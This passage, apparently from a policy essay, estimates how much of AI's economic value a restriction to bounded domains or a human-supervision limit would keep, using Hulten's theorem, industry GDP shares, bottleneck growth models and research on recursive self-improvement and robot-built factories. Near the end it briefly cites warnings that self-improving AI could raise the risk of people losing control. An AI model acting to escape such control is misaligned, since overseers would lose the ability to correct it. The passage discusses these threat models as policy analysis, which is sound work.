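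An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), examined what makes conversational AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence increased persuasion more than tailoring the arguments to the individual did. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so a company that sells AI persuasion has a commercial reason to accept some false claims.

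The donation result doesn't show how much charities would gain if all of them used such systems. An unusually good canvasser may persuade someone to give more in total, or may only get money that would have gone to another charity next week. People who receive ten skilled appeals a day might also stop answering them.

### Private and social value

Suppose two shops each make a profit of $200 on every sofa they sell. One buys an AI sales agent for $10,000 a year and wins 100 sales a year from the other. Its profit rises by $20,000 before the cost of the agent, so the agent's private value to the shop is $10,000. The rival loses $20,000, which leaves the two shops together $10,000 worse off.

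The rival then buys the same agent and wins its customers back. Each shop again sells 500 sofas and is $10,000 poorer than at the start, but neither can stop using the agent without losing customers. The developer has $20,000 of revenue, though the shops together sell no more sofas than before. Part of that revenue pays for electricity and chips that the economy could have used for something else, and the rest is a transfer from the shops to the developer.

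Something similar happened to American cigarette makers after the government banned their television and radio advertising in 1971. They spent less on advertising, and economists who studied the industry found that profits rose, probably because each company had mainly been advertising to defend its market share against the others.

Persuasion can also create value. An AI sales agent that asks about the size of a living room may save people from buying a sofa that doesn't fit, and advertising helps people find products they would otherwise have missed. Lower selling costs help small companies enter a market. The social value in these cases is the better match between buyers and products, which can be larger or smaller than the developer's revenue. If the agent wins customers with false claims, the social value may be negative even when every company involved makes a profit.

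Nobody has a reliable estimate of how persuasion spending divides between these cases. The first case still weakens the objection, because stopping all the shops from using autonomous sales agents would cost society less than the shops are willing to pay for them. Restricting only one shop would cost that shop a great deal. Governments may also value persuasion as a means of influence abroad, and would not judge it by its effect on sales.

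### What supervision would keep

The autonomy limit would still allow supervised AI in open-ended work. If a task takes h hours by hand and a person needs r hours to check the AI's version, supervised AI saves h − r hours. An unattended system saves all h, so supervised AI keeps a fraction 1 − r/h of the labour saving. The times in this table are invented to show how that fraction varies.

| Task | Time by hand | Time to check | Saving kept |
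|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a program | 4 hours | 1 hour | 75% |
| Draft contract | 5 hours | 1 hour | 80% |
| Advertisement for a million people | 40 hours | 1 hour | 98% |
| Customer-service conversation | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 33% |
| Personal sales conversation | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 40% |

The loss is greatest for large numbers of short conversations, because the supervisor has to read the customer's messages as well as the reply. That covers much of customer service and the one-to-one persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Human staff can still use suggested replies, as in the support study, but a 13% saving is small compared with the whole wage a company saves when a system settles the problem alone. Much of what companies lose in sales conversations would have come from their rivals anyway.

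Consumer chat would lose almost nothing under the autonomy limit, because the user reads the answer and decides what to do. In the software study by Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised releases by 10% and synchronous agents raised them by a further 20%, for a combined gain of about 32%. With unattended agents added, the total was about 30%, so they brought no visible increase in releases, although they did produce more commits. People still had to review the unattended agents' pull requests before merging them. Almost all of the measured gain in releases would therefore have been possible under the limit.

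Future gains may depend more on removing the human reviewer. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work. If one of them needed 20 minutes to read a day's code in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Either they read only part of it or other copies of Claude do most of the checking. A rule requiring careful human review would slow the company sharply.

With the times in the table, a programmer who only reviews can approve eight changes in an eight-hour day, four times as many as they could write by hand. Better AI can't raise that number unless it makes the changes quicker to check. One way is to write a formal specification and let a proof checker do part of the review, which would move some of the work into a bounded domain. A capability limit on all powerful AI would rule out this approach, along with the models that write the code.

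## Adding up the bounded share of AI's value

The gains measured so far come from single firms, trials and groups of users. To estimate the gain for a whole economy, economists weight each saving by the affected task's share of that economy. A 40% saving on a task that makes up 0.1% of the economy adds less than a 2% saving on a task that makes up 5%.

### Hulten's theorem

The American economist Charles Hulten proved the rule behind this weighting in 1978. In the form that economists now use for AI, it says that

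economy-wide productivity gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

where s is a task's share of GDP and c is the fraction of the task's cost that AI saves. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example that runs in the other direction. If a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by a fiftieth, or 2%.

The rule works because wages and prices measure what people and machines could produce elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse ships the same orders with $100 less labour. If the workers it no longer needs earn $100 in other jobs, the economy gains $100 of other output, and the calculation doesn't require tracing where the workers went. The sum therefore describes the long run, after people have found new work. It also assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for small savings, because large ones change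 the shares.

A saving measured as a share of sales has to be weighted by sales, and one measured as a share of value added has to be weighted by value added. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) weights each industry by its total sales divided by GDP. These Domar weights add up to more than 1 because the steel in a car counts once in the steelmaker's sales and again in the carmaker's. A manufacturer that sells $100 million of goods and buys $65 million of materials has value added of $35 million. If AI saves it $2 million, that is 2% of sales or 5.7% of value added. Applying the 2% to value added would shrink the gain to $0.7 million, and applying the 5.7% to sales would inflate it to $5.7 million. The sums below use value added throughout.

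### The size of the bounded industries

Manufacturing is a smaller part of the American economy than its place in the debate suggests. Its share was 9.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Facts About Manufacturing*, a digest of official data from the National Association of Manufacturers, a trade association. It was 11.7% in 2013, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which also gives mid-2024 shares of 1.4% for mining, 0.8% for agriculture and 4.5% for construction. The mining share moves with the oil price and has ranged from 0.9% to 2.4% since 2013. Utilities made up 1.5% at the end of 2025, compared with 1.6% at the end of 2005, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Value Added by Industry* (2026). The Bureau puts transport and warehousing at 3.3% in the third quarter of 2025.

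China is very different, with manufacturing at about a quarter of GDP in 2024, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. World figures, from the World Bank and the United Nations, fall in between and are approximate. For research and development (R&D), the table shows spending, since most research takes place inside firms that belong to other industries.

The last three columns give the share of each industry's value added that comes from bounded tasks under the strict, middle and wide definitions. These percentages are judgements, not measurements.

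| Industry | US share of GDP | China | World | Strict | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 9.7% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Mining and utilities | 2.9% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.3% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Agriculture | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Construction | 4.5% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| R&D | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
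| Everything else | 75.4% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Half of manufacturing passes the middle test because production can take place in closed plants, while design, sales, management and most repairs cannot. In transport, the middle column covers warehouses, container ports and railways, and the wide column adds driving on mapped roads. Farming scores low unless the definition includes machines that can only work one field. A quarter of research is bench work that could be done in a closed laboratory, in line with the list of a medical scientist's tasks. The last row allows for bounded tasks in service industries, such as writing software to a specification, controlling office heating and moving stock in a shop's back room.

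### The result

Under the middle definition, the sum for the United States is 10.5% of GDP. Manufacturing contributes 4.85% of GDP (9.7% × 50%), mining and utilities 1.16%, transport and warehousing 0.83%, agriculture 0.08%, construction 0.45%, research 0.85% and everything else 2.26%. The sum counts research inside factories twice, but dropping the research row would lower the total by less than a percentage point.

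The fraction of cost that AI saves is set at 10% for the low estimate and 40% for the high one. The low value is about how much labour per unit fell at the Spanish firms that bought robots. It is slightly high, because those firms saved that fraction of their labour, not of all their value added. The high value is the cut in cost per gram that OpenAI and Ginkgo reported for their protein, one of the largest measured savings in bounded work.

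The objection is about bounded work's share of AI's total value, so the sum also needs an estimate for open-ended work. The last two columns assume that AI saves the same fraction of cost on both kinds of work, but can do only 20% or 50% of open-ended work.

| Place and definition | Bounded work as % of GDP | Gain in GDP at 10% saving | Gain in GDP at 40% saving | Bounded share if AI can do 20% of open-ended work | Bounded share if AI can do 50% |
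|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, strict | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 11% | 5% |
| US, middle | 10.5% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 37% | 19% |
| US, wide | 16.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 50% | 29% |
| China, strict | 4.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 19% | 9% |
| China, middle | 19.1% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 54% | 32% |
| China, wide | 29.5% | 2.9% | 11.8% | 68% | 46% |
| World, strict | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 15% | 7% |
| World, middle | 14.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 45% | 25% |
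| World, wide | 22.6% | 2.3% | 9.0% | 59% | 37% |

Under the middle definition, the United States would gain between $340 billion and $1.4 trillion a year. Even the low figure is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn worldwide. A domain restriction would therefore still leave a large industry, whatever its share of the total.

The bounded share is much less stable than the gain. If AI saves the same fraction of cost everywhere, that fraction cancels out, and the share depends only on how much open-ended work AI can do. Under the middle definition in the United States, the bounded share falls from 37% to 19% as AI goes from doing a fifth of open-ended work to doing half. If AI could do everything, the share would be 10.5%, the same as bounded tasks' share of GDP today. So the objection gets stronger as AI improves, unless engineers bring new work into bounded domains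 at a similar pace.

The bounded share also changes a lot if AI saves more in one kind of work than the other. Suppose AI can do half of open-ended work in the United States. If it saves 40% of costs in bounded domains, where machines can replace whole jobs, but only 15% in open-ended work, where people still have to review the output, the middle estimate of the bounded share rises from 19% to 38%. If it saves 10% in bounded domains, because robots are expensive, and 40% in open-ended work, the estimate falls to about 6%. The evidence from factories and offices is too thin to rule out either case.

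Counting 30% of manufacturing as bounded instead of 50% would lower the American total by 1.9 points and the Chinese total by 5. Raising the figure for everything else from 3% to 6% would add 2.3 points in the United States, almost as much as the whole of mining and utilities. Hardly anyone has measured how much work in service industries is specified or specifiable, and this gap probably adds more uncertainty to the American total than doubts about factories do.

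These shares leave out the supervised open-ended work that the autonomy limit would allow. In the case where the bounded share is 19%, the United States would keep about 60% of AI's value if supervision preserved half of the open-ended gains.

### Dalrymple's 5 to 12%

Answering a question in a mid-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple estimated that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks whose specifications could have unique solutions. He called this a lot, but far less than the prospects for unrestricted AI. It is the only figure for the bounded share from a leading proponent of the restriction. He has published no method for it, and he didn't name a country or year or say whether he had counted industries, jobs or tasks.

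Dalrymple's range is higher than the strict totals in the table, which run from 2.5% for the United States to 4.5% for China, and overlaps with the middle total for the United States. His range is probably higher because he allowed for more specification work. The strict column counts tasks that already have one best answer or could soon have one, such as power dispatch and routing. Dalrymple was describing what might be possible in principle if people had enough time to write long lists of tie-breakers, which could let much of the work that now passes only the middle test pass the strict one.

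With the savings used above, bounded work worth 5 to 12% of GDP would yield a gain of 0.5% to 4.8%. That work would also make up 5 to 12% of AI's value only if AI could do all open-ended work equally well. If AI could do half of the open-ended work, the share would be roughly 10 to 21%. The 16.9% in Dalrymple's calculation about a ten-year restriction falls inside that range, so his two figures are at least compatible.

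A sum of cost savings may leave out the main benefit of a sealed superintelligence, which is designing things that people can't. For example, the current cost of making masks doesn't reflect the benefit of one that filters twice as well at the same price. The same is true of open-ended work, where a superintelligence might find strategies or theories that no consultant or scientist would.

### How the main projections divide the value

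Most projections of AI's effect on the economy use some version of Hulten's sum, but they start with the tasks that language models can do. The best-known list of those tasks comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, gives the most cautious of the prominent estimates. It starts from the estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. Experiments suggest average labour savings of 27%, and labour makes up about 57% of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and 57% gives a total gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

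*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula and gets a far larger answer. Its experiments gave AI to people doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The paper multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get about 20% of GDP. But the formula calls for a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175.1% more per hour needs 64% less labour for each unit, and using that figure gives 7.2%. The paper also leaves out Acemoglu's test of which tasks are profitable to automate, and restoring it would lower the total to 1.7%.

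Neither calculation draws much on evidence from factories. Both rest on experiments in writing, customer support, programming and office analysis, and nearly all of that work is open-ended. Because nobody measured other kinds of work, the two estimates, taken at face value, would put the bounded share close to zero.

In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. They explicitly assumed that AI could not automate jobs in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. They estimated that AI could automate 46% of the tasks in American office administration and 44% in law, but only 6% in construction and 4% in repair and maintenance. These percentages indicate where chatbots can work, not whether other machines could help builders or mechanics.

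The bounded share of AI's value depends heavily on which kind of AI is counted, as two McKinsey estimates show. In 2018, before large language models were in wide use, its analysts estimated that AI could create $3.5–5.8 trillion of value a year, with $1.2–2.0 trillion, or about 34%, in supply chains and manufacturing. In 2023 they estimated that generative AI could create $2.6–4.4 trillion a year, with about three-quarters in customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and R&D. Of these four, only software engineering and R&D could take place in bounded domains, and only in part. The two studies covered different technologies and used different categories, so they don't show that AI had become less valuable in factories.

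A newer McKinsey report, *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, with software agents accounting for 44 points and robots for 13. Robots therefore account for 23% of the automatable hours, which is in the range of the middle and wide results for the United States when AI can do half of open-ended work. The comparison is loose because some robots work outside bounded domains, such as those that care for people at home, and some agents work within them, such as those that schedule power stations.

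Researchers have begun to correct the bias towards language models. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) points out that the usual measures exclude most physical tasks by construction, and that the tasks they do include tend to be in better-paid jobs. The paper therefore scores occupations, industries and places by their exposure to what developers of physical AI hope to achieve, regardless of what robots can do now or whether buying them would pay. It also describes a study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff that scores physical tasks against robots that developers have already demonstrated. The first measure is likely to overstate exposure over the next decade, and the second is likely to understate it if robots improve quickly.

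Exposure to any kind of machine may not lead to economic gains. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) measures exposure by simulating how much time current models would save workers on each task, and stresses that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses. In the study of software developers, for example, a 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. If projections overstate the gain from exposed office work, they understate the bounded share of AI's value even before counting robots.

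Some critics think research is the largest omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses the most important channels at the start, including the possibility that cheap computing could speed up R&D and double productivity growth. A sum weighted by spending undervalues research because other firms copy and build on the results. In their article on AI and research, Epoch AI's Erdil and Barnett estimate that all American R&D, public and private, contributes about 0.4 percentage points of annual productivity growth, half of the total.

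Doubling that contribution for ten years would add about 4% to output, roughly six times Acemoglu's estimate. If only the quarter of research that could take place in a closed laboratory sped up this much, the gain would be closer to 1%, or less if ideas or clinical trials held research back. A 1% gain would match the whole middle gain for the United States at the low saving. Including research would therefore raise both sides of the comparison, and would favour the bounded side only if closed laboratories accounted for a larger share of the benefit than of the work.

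Projections that weight tasks by wages also ignore income that goes to the owners of equipment and buildings. Power stations and chip plants earn much of their value added from equipment, and better control can raise the return on it without saving any labour. But AI can do little to increase rent, which makes up a large part of the 21.2% of American GDP that the Economic Report of the President attributes to finance, insurance and real estate. This includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Removing rent from the open-ended total would raise the bounded share by a few percentage points.

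### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay, so it misses benefits beyond the price, most clearly those of free chat assistants. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate $97 billion in benefits to American users in 2024, about a third of a percent of GDP and comparable to the whole strict gain for the United States at the low saving. Almost all of this benefit comes from open-ended work, so leaving it out overstates the bounded share of AI's value.

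GDP also includes spending that brings little benefit, such as what rival shops pay for AI sales agents that only win back each other's customers. Counting this work at its market price overstates the value of open-ended domains. The error could be as large as the one about chat assistants, but nobody knows what fraction of persuasion cancels out.

Counting safety and time tends to favour bounded domains, if the definition is wide enough to include driving. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at between $13 million and $14 million, based on what people pay to reduce small risks to their lives. If driverless cars eventually prevented half of these deaths, the benefit would be about $260 billion a year. A 40% cost saving on the part of American transport and warehousing that fits the wide definition would be worth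 about $300 billion, so counting lives would nearly double the value of automating transport. GDP also omits the hours people spend driving themselves to work, because nobody pays them for it.

Medicine is harder to assign to one side. National accounts record a drug's price but not the extra years of life it brings, which are often worth far more to the patient. A closed laboratory can do only part of the work of developing a new drug. It seems fair to credit bounded work with much of the benefit if patients would not have had the drug without the laboratory, but most of the credit belongs elsewhere if clinical trials were the main obstacle.

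Lower pollution is another benefit that has no price in most countries, and it comes mainly from bounded work such as running power plants, kilns and cooling systems. The IEA's potential saving of 13 exajoules is about 3% of the world's final energy use. If emissions fell in proportion, that would avoid around 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $100 a tonne, the benefit would be $110 billion, or about 0.1% of world output, far less than the 1.4% the world would gain under the middle definition even at the low saving.

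## How bottlenecks and growth change the share

Hulten's sum works for small savings but not when AI makes some work many times more productive, because industries depend on each other's output. A town with ten times as many bricks but the same number of bricklayers won't build ten times as many houses. Bricks become cheap, bricklaying becomes the main cost of a house, and the next improvement in brickmaking is worth very little.

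### The formula and a worked example

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the formula

Y = [Σ βᵢAᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output relative to today's, so it starts at 1, and Σ means adding up over all sectors. βᵢ is sector i's share of today's economy, and the shares add up to 1. Aᵢ is the sector's productivity relative to today's, so a sector that AI makes ten times as productive has an A of 10. σ is the elasticity of substitution between sectors. It measures how easily one sector's output can replace another's, like the earlier number for how poorly extra code replaces a reviewer's time. ρ is σ rewritten in the form the formula needs.

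Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. Bounded work makes up 25% of the economy, slightly more than the wide estimate for the world, and open-ended work makes up 55%. AI can't improve the remaining 20%. To find total output, divide each share by that sector's productivity, add the results, and divide 1 by the total.

| AI makes this ten times as productive | Sum of the three sectors | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
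| Nothing | 0.25 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Bounded work | 0.025 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.775 | 1.29 | 29% |
| Open-ended work | 0.25 + 0.055 + 0.20 = 0.505 | 1.98 | 98% |
| Both | 0.025 + 0.055 + 0.20 = 0.28 | 3.57 | 257% |

The two separate gains add up to 127%, about half of the joint gain of 257%. The other 130 points appear only when AI improves both kinds of work, because each kind then stops holding back the other. Bounded work's share of the joint gain therefore depends on which improvement is counted first. If bounded work is counted first, it adds 29 of the 257 points, or 11%. If it is counted after open-ended work has improved, it raises the gain from 98% to 257%, adding 159 points, or 62% of the total.

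The difference comes from what people spend money on. Once open-ended work is ten times as productive, it takes up only 11% of spending, and bounded work's share rises from 25% to about 50%. An improvement in factories and power grids then affects about twice as much of the economy.

Both figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different policies. A government that allows AI only in bounded domains gets 11% of the gain from unrestricted AI, while one that bans it only in those domains loses 62% of that gain. Critics of a domain restriction can fairly use the 11%, since the restriction gives up AI in open-ended domains. Averaging the two figures gives 37%, but that doesn't correspond to any policy.

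The autonomy limit preserves much more of the gain because it still allows supervised AI in open-ended work. If people using supervised AI were three times as productive at that work, output would rise by 145%, or 56% of the unrestricted gain.

The gap between the two orders doesn't depend much on the assumptions. With a σ of 0.3, the joint gain falls from 257% to 98%, but bounded work's share is still 13% counted first and 59% counted last. The formula also assumes that workers and machines stay in their old sectors. If they could move to wherever they were most needed, the joint gain would rise to 387% and the two shares would be 12% and 60%. The size of the bounded sector matters more. If it is 10.5% of the economy, the middle estimate for the United States, and the part AI can't improve is still 20%, the shares fall to 4% and 35%.

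### What growth models find about weak links

Economists call a task a weak link if shortages there limit everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider the extreme case in which AI does some tasks with infinite productivity. Output then grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2%. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise output by less than 20% with a σ of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5, and by nearly 240% with 0.75.

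Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 between tasks. Most estimates of how easily machines replace workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ between tasks must be lower than this because those estimates include the gains from automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing were a good substitute for other work, its share would probably have grown.

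The same formula implies a limit on what better AI can achieve inside a fixed set of bounded domains. In the example with a σ of 0.5, making bounded work infinitely productive would raise output by 33%, 4 points more than the tenfold improvement. If engineers moved another 15% of the economy from open-ended work into bounded sites, the tenfold improvement would raise output by 56%. So people under a domain restriction would gain far more from widening the bounded domains than from making the AI inside them more capable.

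American history gives some support for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. A restriction with a permanent list of approved sites would resemble this scenario. The estimate is fragile, however, because Jones and Tonetti used a language model to classify which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, their method shows almost no difference between how fast machines and workers improved.

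Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the model's income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people get better at their work, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

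Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of Jones's analysis in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Past data can't settle that disagreement, since no earlier machine could move from one task to another as easily as AI might.

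These models also don't include a domain restriction. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, uses a single constant to represent how human and AI labour depend on each other. It leaves out rules that could keep AI from doing certain jobs, such as those of lawyers and judges. A domain restriction is a much broader rule of this kind, so the model's forecasts are for growth without one.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains from AI have to wait until it can do the vast majority of weak links, but large harms might not. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If Jones is right, a restriction would give up the least economic value in its early years, when the danger might already be serious.

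### Research or broad automation

Erdil and Barnett argue in an article for Epoch AI that research will not be AI's main contribution. Leaders of AI companies often expect that it will be, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that AI's effect on scientific progress may surpass everything else. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett credit only 0.4 points of that, or about 20%, to R&D. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, experience on the job, and the spread of known techniques.

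Their other argument is that labour affects output more than R&D does. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they think is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. They also consider a well-known study that assumes research causes all growth in total factor productivity, but even its figures imply that 1% more research spending raises output by only about 0.3%, half as much as labour does. Businesses seem to judge the balance similarly, spending about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D.

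In a review, the economists Trammell and Korinek partly agree. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating R&D would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

One reply is that the data understate the value of research. Companies can't charge for ideas that others copy, so low R&D spending may reflect low profits rather than low value. Erdil and Barnett accept this possibility but doubt the effect is large enough to make research the source of most productivity growth, since productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons.

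Another reply challenges Erdil and Barnett's evidence from history. They note that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much of research without a dramatic acceleration in science. But these tools left the remaining steps to people, who can hold only a few things in mind, can work only limited hours, and need decades of training. If those people are the weak links, automating everything around them would have little effect until AI could replace them too.

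Critics also expect AI to take over AI research earlier than most jobs. The researchers are expensive, their employers understand the work, and few regulations would prevent automating it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, closed laboratories would capture only a modest part of AI's value, however productive they became. But the rest need not lie in offices, because the labour they want to automate includes work in factories and warehouses, and bounded sites could make much of the equipment behind capital deepening.

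### AI that improves AI research

Growth could depart from the historical pattern if AI improved its own development. Better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of this loop depends on the product of its elasticities, meaning the percentage by which each step changes when the previous step changes by 1%.

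Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms lets a company do 8% more useful research, and the extra research improves the next algorithms by 6%. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.75, and their product is 0.6. Because this is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the loop fades unless something else drives it. If the extra research improved the next algorithms by 12%, the product would be 1.2 and each round would add more than the one before.

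Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the paper's co-authors, calls these estimates very loose in a note. The least certain step is how much AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms as it becomes more capable. METR lists several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

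The need for experiments could be the main bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett observe that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that efficiency gains depend on experiments. If research effort were the only input, they would consider a runaway loop about as likely as not. If effort and experiments had an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in manufacturing, the loop would stop after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

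Extra researchers may also have to wait for one another, because some research steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that such limits on parallel research could slow the loop.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*. Their model includes two kinds of feedback: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Much of the difference is probably because Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on past decades, while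 Davidson and colleagues base it on recent progress in AI.

This loop mostly needs open-ended AI. A company could run the experiments in a sealed data centre, but someone has to choose the questions and judge whether a new model is better in ways that matter. The loop also produces a more capable general system, and nobody can write down everything that system must not do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, which domain restrictions are meant to prevent.

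Some parts of AI research are bounded. For example, an AI could rewrite a calculation to run faster, and a proof checker could confirm that the new version returns the same numbers. Speedups like this lower the cost of running existing models, but they don't supply the new ideas the loop depends on. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at wider economic work. A sealed research system might then improve rapidly while adding little to the rest of the economy.

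The loop also runs through chips. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is therefore the most physical one, and chip factories are among the easiest sites to bound. But these odds assume that AI has already automated AI research. If AI were restricted to bounded domains, more chip plants could still be built, but the chips would have fewer uses.

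### Robots that build robot factories

Forethought's researchers call a similar loop in physical production, in which robots build factories that make more robots, an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and then machines build products atom by atom. They discuss how output might eventually double every week, and think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software. One likely reason is that copying a factory requires no new idea, while each improvement in software tends to be harder to find than the last.

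*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most concrete estimate. Binder used the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and asked how fast the system could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. In his model, output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. It doubled every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

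Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without more workers to run them. Robots remove that limit because factories can make them. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. Manufacturers of precision reducers, the gears that let robot joints move accurately, can supply only enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current humanoid output, but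 Binder's forecast would require enough for at least 20 million. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers build new plants, but until they open, output can't grow much faster than it does now.

Binder's most important finding for the domain restriction is that the workforce of his fast-growing economy is overwhelmingly industrial. It consists of machines such as robotic arms, excavators and cranes, and he says that whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers is irrelevant to the speed of growth. Much of the industrial work could take place in mines, smelters and factories designed for machines. Dalrymple's mask example already includes a factory that builds other factories. Construction would be the hardest part to bound, though a fenced site on empty land is much easier to describe than a street full of people.

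But Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, already exists. Such an AI could also design the plants, arrange supplies and deal with unexpected breakdowns, which are mostly open-ended tasks. Under containment, an AGI might still do part of this work, since it could design factories for much simpler controllers to run. Under the autonomy limit, people would have to approve the open-ended decisions, so the supply of people could limit growth again.

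Binder argues that if people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other tasks can take on the remaining one. By the same reasoning, it can grow only fivefold if people must do a fifth of the tasks, and twofold if they must do half. Roughly half of manufacturing fails the middle test for bounded work. A domain restriction would also keep many office workers in their present jobs, so fewer could move into industry. Engineers would have to shrink the open-ended part of industrial work to a few per cent before bounded sites could multiply output many times over.

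Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because prices would fall as goods became plentiful, so his forecast can be compatible with weak links. In the worked example, even unlimited output from bounded work raises the total by only 33%, because people still want lessons, medical care and legal advice. The limit may be looser in poor countries, where people spend more of their income on food, housing and power. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

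## Strategic value: military strength, security and industrial capacity

Strategic value differs from wealth because a government preparing for war may want little except what factories make, and it compares that output with what its rivals can make.

### Gains relative to a rival

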